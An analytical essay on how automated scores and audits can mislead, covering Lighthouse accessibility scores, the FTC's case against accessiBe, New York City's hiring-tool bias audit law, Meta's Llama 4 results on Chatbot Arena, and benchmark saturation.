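Lighthouse, Google's free page-auditing tool, gives web pages an accessibility score out of 100. The web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to exclude as many people as possible from a page while keeping the score perfect. Matuzović's *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* begins with a simple, accessible page containing some text, a link and a form, and then makes it worse:

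1. He hid the whole page and had a script reveal it, so a visitor saw nothing if the script failed to load.
2. He marked the page's content as hidden from assistive technology, which left a screen reader with nothing to read.
3. He removed the outline that shows keyboard users where they are on the page, and then disabled the keys.
4. For people who use the high-contrast mode in Windows, he gave the text the same colour as the background.
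5. He hid the mouse pointer and disabled clicking.
6. He made the page 97% transparent, and shrank the text to one pixel to disable the simplified reading view in Apple's Safari browser.
7. He encoded the text so that even people who opened the page's source code would struggle to read it.

The page still scored 100.

By October 2021, Lighthouse had started flagging two of these tricks, the hidden content and the transparency. Matuzović got around the first change by making the link and form fields unreachable by keyboard, and the second by using a different command for the same visual effect. McBarnet saw the same problem in precise tax rules, where closing one route shows people where to look for the next.

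The demonstration shows that a page nobody can use can get a perfect score, but not how often high scores mislead, since no business would publish such a page. Matuzović didn't intend it as an attack on Lighthouse, which he uses regularly. Next to the score, Google displays a notice that software can detect only some accessibility problems and that developers should also test by hand. But developers like to post their scores on social media, where they can easily leave out the notice.

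### The overlay that promised compliance

An accessibility overlay is software that adjusts a web page during a visit without permanently changing the underlying code. The Israeli company accessiBe sold one, accessWidget, for $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the company advertised that one line of code would meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and that an AI process would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. The software would then, it said, rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

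The FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. Manual tests of sites with the overlay found failures at levels A and AA in industries from banking to restaurants. Pictures of filet mignon and bison had descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate", which would pass a scanner that checked only whether images had descriptions. On a mortgage calculator, a screen reader said "text" where a sighted customer saw a down payment of 20%. Keyboard users got stuck in a reservation form and couldn't move to another month.

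The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they examined by hand. It said the company had paid for reviews that looked independent, including $1,900 for a blog post that the company approved before publication.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on April 21, 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. For 20 years, the company may not claim that its automated products can make or keep any website WCAG-compliant unless it has competent and reliable evidence, produced objectively by qualified people using methods accepted in the profession. Before customers pay, accessiBe must also tell them that the overlay won't fix outside pages, such as another company's checkout, unless those pages use it too.

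One provision addresses selective reporting. accessiBe must keep the tests it relied on for a claim, and any tests it has that contradict the claim, for five years after it last makes the claim. An investigator can then see the results that the company chose not to advertise.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In its *FTC Settlement Statement*, accessiBe strongly disagreed with them and said internal reviews and an outside expert had indicated that they rested largely on outdated information and flawed testing methods. The investigation covered 2019 to 2022, and accessiBe says it now has new management. It also described its product as one of the few affordable options for businesses. No court has weighed the evidence, and the company's statement does not include its own testers' findings.

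accessiBe also pointed out that the FTC had not challenged its ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). This is true, but the ADA has no detailed technical standard for private companies' websites, which makes a claim of ADA compliance harder to disprove than a claim about WCAG.

If the allegations are right, accessiBe broke consumer law by making deceptive claims. But many of its small-business customers may have installed the overlay in good faith, believing that they had done what the law required.

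### What scans are good for

The Government Digital Service recommends scans despite the barriers they missed in its own test. They are quick and often free, they can cover many pages, and developers can run them after every code change. Even the sceptical essay *Automated testing won’t solve web accessibility* recommends them for catching new faults in a site that used to work.

Automated scans also let researchers examine a large part of the web. Every year WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, runs its WAVE scanner on the home pages of the top million websites. It counts a fault as an error only if the fault very probably violates WCAG. WebAIM (2025) reported that six kinds of fault, including low-contrast text, missing image descriptions and unlabelled form fields, accounted for 96% of detected errors. A law that required only a clean scan would remove many barriers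 if people obeyed it.

WebAIM found detectable failures on 95.9% of home pages in 2026, up from 94.8% in 2025 but down from 97.8% in 2019, according to yearly figures collected by Ott. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. Low-contrast text appeared on 84% of home pages, according to Retail Focus.

Part of the increase reflects bigger pages. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 1,437 elements per home page in 2026, about 14% more than the 1,257 that WebAIM counted a year earlier. Errors per element fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%. But WebAIM advises against judging a site by that ratio alone, since a developer can lower it by adding harmless elements without removing any barriers.

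Only 4.1% of home pages pass the scan, and many of those may still be inaccessible. If 1% of home pages were truly accessible, about three-quarters of the pages that pass would have barriers that the scanner missed.

WebAIM also found that home pages using ARIA, a set of code labels meant to help assistive technology, averaged 57 errors in 2025, while pages without it averaged 27. Pages with ARIA tend to be more complex, so the labels may not have caused the extra errors. Still, having accessibility code does not reliably indicate that a page is accessible. Over a third of the ARIA menus in the study introduced barriers because developers had left out some of the necessary code.

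### Legal duties and actual results

WebAIM's figures don't show how many companies break the law, because the sample spans many countries and includes sites with no legal duty to conform. Pages on .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, had far fewer errors than average in 2025, at 19.6 per page. Legal duties may be one reason, and another may be that government sites rarely carry advertising, which WebAIM found to be among the strongest predictors of errors.

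The evidence is more direct for federal agencies, which have had to follow Section 508 for decades. The General Services Administration's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* drew on responses from 212 agencies, parent agencies and components. Their average conformance score was 1.96 on a 5-point scale. Fewer than half of their most used websites, documents and other technology conformed fully, and about half of the agencies said they did not routinely test for accessibility. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) acknowledged better purchasing practices but said the government still fell short of its legal obligations.

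These failures are breaches of the standard, and the agencies reported them themselves. The score is an imprecise measure of accessibility, though. GSA's *Accessibility Conformance Outcomes*, a chapter of the assessment, cautions that the results cover only the technology agencies tested and reported. A thorough agency that finds many faults may therefore look worse than a careless one that tests only its best website.

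It is also hard to tell whether accessibility is improving, because the government changed the criteria for 2025 and GSA treats the results as a new baseline. The previous year's assessment found that 23% of the most visited public websites conformed fully, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment*. FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds* reports that GSA has asked Congress to clarify the law and strengthen enforcement.

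### Testing with disabled users

FedScoop also reported that most agencies don't test technology with disabled people before releasing it. In such a test, a disabled person tries to complete a task, such as booking a table, with the software they normally use.

Such a test can reveal problems that checking one element at a time would miss. In one of the FTC's examples, a screen reader announced that a menu's dessert tab was selected while the page listed appetisers. A scanner might detect no error in the tab's code, but a blind customer trying to order dessert would soon discover the problem. Other customers could get through a restaurant's or shop's own site and then be unable to book or pay, because that page belonged to another company and didn't work with their software.

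User tests are slower and more expensive than scans, and a few participants can't represent every disability. Five blind testers may find the broken menu but will not notice that a video lacks captions. The Government Digital Service therefore advises teams to combine scans with manual checks, an accessibility audit and user testing.

### How newer laws handle proof

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, as Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* notes. It covers products such as computers and smartphones, and services such as online shopping and consumer banking. Companies still mostly declare their own conformance. A manufacturer assesses its product, keeps technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A service provider must explain in its terms and conditions, or a similar public document,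 how the service meets the requirements. A company that claims an exemption because compliance would be too burdensome also makes that assessment itself, but generally has to document it.

The Act does not generally require an independent test before a product goes on sale. But national authorities can demand the documentation and compare it with the product, so they have more to check than the company's statement that it complies.

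In the United States, a 2024 rule under Title II of the ADA requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. It doesn't require a certificate or any particular test. If a site falls slightly short, the government can still comply by showing that the failure affects disabled people's access so little that they can use the same service with substantially equivalent speed, privacy, independence and ease. A test with disabled users could be strong evidence of this, but a scan score is little help.

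Nobody has had to meet the new technical standard yet. Larger governments were due to comply by April 24, 2026, but four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it. The deadline is now April 26, 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more, and April 26, 2028 for smaller ones and special districts, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*. Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* notes that the department changed only the dates but has signalled that it will review the requirements further.

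## New York City's hiring-tool audits: pooled averages and self-declared exemption

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a test for hiring software, down to the formula, but sets no standard that the software has to meet, which is the reverse of web accessibility law.

The City Council passed the law in 2021 because of worries that software for sorting job applicants might favour some groups over others. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) called the law's audit mandate the most developed of those in the American and European laws it discussed.

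### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion by using machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

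The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor first works out the selection rate of each group, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

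If 40% of Hispanic women get an interview and 50% of the most selected group do, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The published summary must give the number of applicants in each group as well as the rates and ratios, so a reader can redo the arithmetic. The rule does not require ratios by age or disability.

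The law sets no passing mark for the audit. Federal guidelines on employee selection, which use the same calculation, generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city did not adopt that threshold. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require any specific action, whatever the result.

One of the rule's worked examples describes an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but white men have 0.47 and Asian women 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, much as the Forest Service could have approved its ski resort even after predicting the loss of the deer.

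The employer might still violate other laws. The department's guidance points out that federal, state and city laws prohibit discrimination, and a published ratio of 0.33 would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. That legal risk gives an employer with bad results a good reason to fix or drop the tool, but also a reason to conclude that the audit law doesn't cover it.

### How employers decide that they are exempt

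The Council's phrase "substantially assist or replace" could describe a lot of software. The final rule limits it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose a company gives each applicant three equally weighted scores, from software, a recruiter and a written exercise. The software score assists the decision, but the company doesn't need an audit because that score weighs no more than either of the others. It would need one if the software counted for 34% and the others for 33% each.

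The official weights can also be misleading. If the recruiter and the person marking the exercise both give nearly everyone between 60 and 70, while the software's scores range from 10 to 95, the ranking will mostly follow the software. The company could still truthfully say that the software counts for only a third of the total score.

Under the rule and guidance, an employer also doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés with AI or to use AI to decide whom to invite to apply, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. The law generally applies only when the job is tied to an office in the city or the employment agency using the tool is located there.

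No one has to approve an employer's conclusion that it is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers' discretion as "unfettered", and Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that the decision is essentially left to companies. Neither the rule nor the guidance calls for an exempt employer to write down its reasons. The European Accessibility Act is stricter here, since a company that claims that compliance would be too burdensome generally has to document its assessment.

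The city had some reason to narrow the law, since a broad reading of "substantially assist" might have covered a simple keyword filter that recruiters rarely look at. The department said it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, software makers and advocacy groups. It later widened a different part of the definition, on what counts as machine learning or AI. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the Council that the department had tried to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants. But the test depends on how an employer weighs a score, which only the employer knows.

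### How pooled data can hide one employer's results

An employer that accepts that the law applies may not have to publish figures about its own applicants. Many employers often use the same tool, and an auditor may combine their records. Here is what can happen when two of them do this:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.5 |
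| Employer B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Pooled | 270 of 500 (54%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.9 |

At Employer A, a woman is half as likely as a man to move forward. But Employer B supplied 400 of the 500 women, so its results largely determine the pooled rate, and Employer A can publish the pooled ratio of 0.9.

The rule allows an employer to rely on a pooled audit if it gave its own records to the auditor or has never used the tool before. The employers don't need to hire for similar jobs, so a hospital's nurses and a bank's analysts can be averaged together. The summary must explain where the data came from, but the rule doesn't require separate results for each employer.

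Pooling can serve a legitimate purpose. A company that hired from 20 applicants last year can't learn much from its own ratio, because one or two decisions would change it a lot. Pooled records are also better for showing whether a tool tends to favour men across many workplaces. But they are a poor guide to what the tool does at any one workplace, which is what an applicant there would want to know.

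Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose one employer selects 10% of its applicants, whatever their sex, and another selects 50%. If 400 women and 100 men apply to the first, and 100 women and 400 men apply to the second, together they select 90 of 500 women and 210 of 500 men. The women's pooled selection rate is 0.43 times the men's, although neither employer favoured men. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In both cases, the remedy is to publish each employer's figures next to the pooled ones.

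### Test data, small groups and the median

If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, an employer may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from actual use of the tool. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for the test data, so the auditor decides both. An employer with three years of adequate records can't use test data. But some employers don't ask applicants about their race or sex, and the guidance forbids guessing either, for example with software. These employers may use test data, so their audits may cover no real applicants. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how it was obtained.

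An auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Another of the rule's worked examples has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, so the limit is about 51 people. The only combined group in that example with a ratio below the federal threshold of 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. There are 17 of them, so the auditor could omit their ratio.

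A sensible reason for the exclusion is that a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor must justify leaving a group out and still report its size and selection rate, so a determined reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The rule has a bigger weakness with tools that score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

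An employer also has some control over timing. It must publish its most recent audit, so it can replace a result it dislikes by commissioning another audit that uses records from a different period. The guidance allows such limits on the data, though the audit should explain them. The rule requires a new audit after a year, but not when the software's maker changes the tool before then.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore produce quite different reports on the same tool.

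### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only nineteen published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the required postings with the help of student investigators, and most of the employers they checked had posted neither an audit report nor a notice. They called their study *Null Compliance* because an investigator who finds no postings can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, such as letting it count for a third of the decision or using it only to find people who haven't applied yet. It may also be using a tool that the law covers and ignoring its duties.

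So the city can't tell from a low number of reports whether employers are disobeying the law, have arranged their hiring to stay outside it, or don't use the software. For the same reason, it can't take a lack of proven breaches as evidence that the law is working.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

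The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to a report on the audit by Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

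Even with a working telephone line, the department would probably not receive many complaints. Under its guidance, complainants should give the name and type of the tool and describe any notice they received. A rejected applicant whose employer never sent a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

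Nobody has ruled on the 17 alleged breaches, which would be violations of the law rather than letter-only compliance. One company may account for several of them, so they don't show that about half of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies also aren't typical, because the department found them through Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits. The review therefore could not catch an employer that failed to publish a required audit. Employers that wrongly declare themselves exempt are much harder to find, because investigators have no published audit to criticise.

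The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Six months earlier, Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the job.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

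### What changed in 2026

A new mayor appointed Samuel Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the Council in May that the department had authority to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, but employed only 409. The many enforcement actions he listed involved delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none were under Local Law 144.

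The city may still act. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools.

More investigators could catch more breaches, and interviews could reveal how heavily recruiters rely on a score. But an employer that gives its software a third of the weight in a decision would still comply with the rule. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) showed no amendment when the city's web page for the rule was saved in July 2026.

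The Council has meanwhile turned to AI in general. A package of bills announced in September would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). The word "pass" suggests a standard, which Local Law 144 lacks. The Council will still need to decide who sets it and which systems it covers.

### Averages in AI test reports

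Reports on AI models usually average over test items instead of employers, but the average can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful requests and reports that it refused 97% of them. The 30 failures might be scattered across every subject, or they might all be among 40 requests about forging prescriptions, in which case the model fails 75% of the time on that subject and never on the others. The developer would report 97% either way. The score would also stay at 97% if an update fixed all 30 failures and introduced 30 new ones. When a developer combines results from several groups, such as languages, the average also depends on how much weight each group gets.

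*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers and researchers publish the overall score along with each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and the score for that answer. A reader could then find the cluster of forged prescriptions or identify faulty questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such data to find the overlap between safety benchmarks.

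One of the proposal's examples is MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Newer models score markedly higher overall on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU. The newer models may be more capable, or they may have seen the questions during training, and the overall scores can't be used to tell which. Another example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of OpenAI's GPT models, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

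Privacy is the most obvious objection in hiring, where an "item" is a person. A file listing each applicant's sex, race, job and result could easily identify one of 17 Native American women. But the numbers of men and women who applied, and the numbers of each whom the tool selected, are enough to reveal the problem at Employer A. An independent auditor could examine the individual records in confidence. Most AI benchmarks consist of written questions and raise fewer privacy problems, unless a developer has taken the questions from its users' conversations. The proposal asks for release only "whenever legally and ethically feasible".

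Cost is a weaker objection for a developer that has already run the test. Every run produces item-level results, which people routinely discard after calculating the overall score. Putting those results into a common format takes more work. The proposal comes with a public archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. According to the proposal, though, keeping such data up to date across many benchmarks would be too much for any single research group.

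Leakage is harder to deal with. Once the questions and answers are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, by accident or on purpose, inflating those models' scores. A developer could publish the subject and score of each item and keep the wording secret, but outsiders couldn't check whether the questions were any good. It could instead give the full set to a regulator, or publish the questions only after retiring them.

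According to the proposal, leakage is manageable compared with the harm of relying on scores that nobody can check. Item-level results can also help detect leakage. If a model does much better on questions that have been public for years than on new ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the old ones.

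## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: choosing the benchmark and the version that is scored

Meta voluntarily entered its Llama 4 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare AI models by voting on their answers, so it did not breach a legal duty to test. The case matters because it let researchers measure how much a score rises when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result. Developers can do the same under any testing rule that lets them choose which version to test and which results to report.

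### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site started in 2023 with academic backing, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Visitors can ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed list of questions for a developer to train a model on.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that:

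chance that A beats B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

If model A wins two-thirds of its votes against model B, A is twice as strong as B. If B also wins two-thirds of its votes against C, A is four times as strong as C and should beat it 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. The site converts these strengths into points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%.

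*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that this method depends on an unbiased sample of each model's results. A developer that sees several ratings and publishes only the highest violates that condition.

### One Maverick on the leaderboard, another for download

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, also advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

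Within days, LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the company had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which was in 32nd place by April 11, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

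Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The news report that carried the reply, now in the AI Incident Database, noted that Meta's conduct was not explicitly against the leaderboard's rules. Meta had labelled the version as experimental, so its announcement was literally true, but readers had to notice three words to realise that the rating belonged to a different model from the one Meta was offering.

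A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in other benchmarks. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's generative AI work, called this "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality users saw to software implementations that still needed stabilising. The LMArena episode doesn't contradict his denial, since a company can tune a model to please voters without training it on test questions.

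Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, also reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. If so, Llama 4's published results presented the best scores of several models as if they came from one.

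### What private testing gives a developer

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models being tested before release, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They also found 16 Meta variants on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the private variants' scores.

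Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also describes an experiment on the live site, in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Cohere could have published the higher number in each case.

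Private testing also supplies training data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. These prompts help a developer prepare for future votes because prompts often recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

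To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, with another AI model as the judge:

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
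| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge declined slightly. This suggests that the copies had mostly learned to answer the kind of prompt Arena visitors write.

### How much of a rating can be luck

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each rating contains some random error, because each variant meets different voters and prompts. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high:

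| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants add the most to a developer's score. Going from 27 variants to 50 adds only two more points, so a limit would have to be very low to make much difference. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of about three variants at a time.

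An error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. The identical copies in the Cohere experiment had margins of error of about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these were the usual 95% margins. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places where models have similar scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size and the importance of the effect. In the paper's simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points according to one passage, but testing 20 raised it by about 50 according to another. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between the simulated variants, which determines the result. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table would show about the same gain for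 50 equally good variants if the random error were 5 points instead of 10. Both sides therefore accept that selection raises ratings, and they disagree mainly about how much ratings vary.

LMArena also said, correctly, that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can pick the higher of two ratings benefits from such random variation.

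LMArena's best argument is that the part of a rating that is due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. For example, a variant might leave private testing with 3,000 votes and a rating that is 20 points too high. If the site pools those votes with new ones, the error falls to about 12 points after 2,000 new votes and about 2 points after 27,000.

However, fresh votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. If voters like long answers with emoticons, a variant that writes them will keep its high rating. LMArena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works only if the developer then releases that model. Meta released a different one, which ranked 30 places lower, and random error is a poor explanation for so large a drop.

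### What the leaderboard changed

The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It also said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles and accused the critics of leaving out models such as Llama. But the paper lists open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and the two figures add up to 38.6%. LMArena replied to the training experiment that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so a gain there doesn't show an equal gain on the leaderboard.

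The site has since revised its rules several times. Under the policy of May 27, 2025, LMArena (2025) marked a new model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A developer could therefore test exactly 10, gain about 15 points according to the table above, and publish a score without the label. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site fixed this in September 2025 by applying a "preliminary" label to any model first tested anonymously. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind its public ratings and keep a list of retired models.

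Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can evaluate the model again.

The site did not adopt the critics' first recommendation, to publish every score, including those of private variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing is complete. Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that a score may change, but they can't tell whether the developer chose that score from two attempts or 27.

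### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

A developer can get a good result without 27 variants by choosing a benchmark that all the leading models pass. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in 60 text benchmarks, many of them found in the reports that major developers publish about their models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable.

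To measure this, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They then converted the result, R, into an index between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The saturation index is about 0.93, which counts as very high. If the fifth-best model scored 75% instead, the index would be about 0.03. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

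The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for benchmark size. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the comparison, they used the square root of the number of questions, so they treated a 400-question test as if it had 20. With all 400 questions counted, the index in the first example would drop from 0.93 to 0.24. When the researchers made this change across their sample, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. Their evidence therefore supports the ranking of benchmarks by saturation better than it supports the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

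A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce uncertainty, but lower uncertainty is also a real advantage of a longer test. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, while requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

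A saturated test can't separate models because few of its questions still produce different answers. If every leading model gets the same 475 questions right on a 500-question test, and another 10 questions have faulty answer keys, only 15 are left to show which model is better. A lead of two or three could easily be luck. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this in a formal model, where a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't help rank them.

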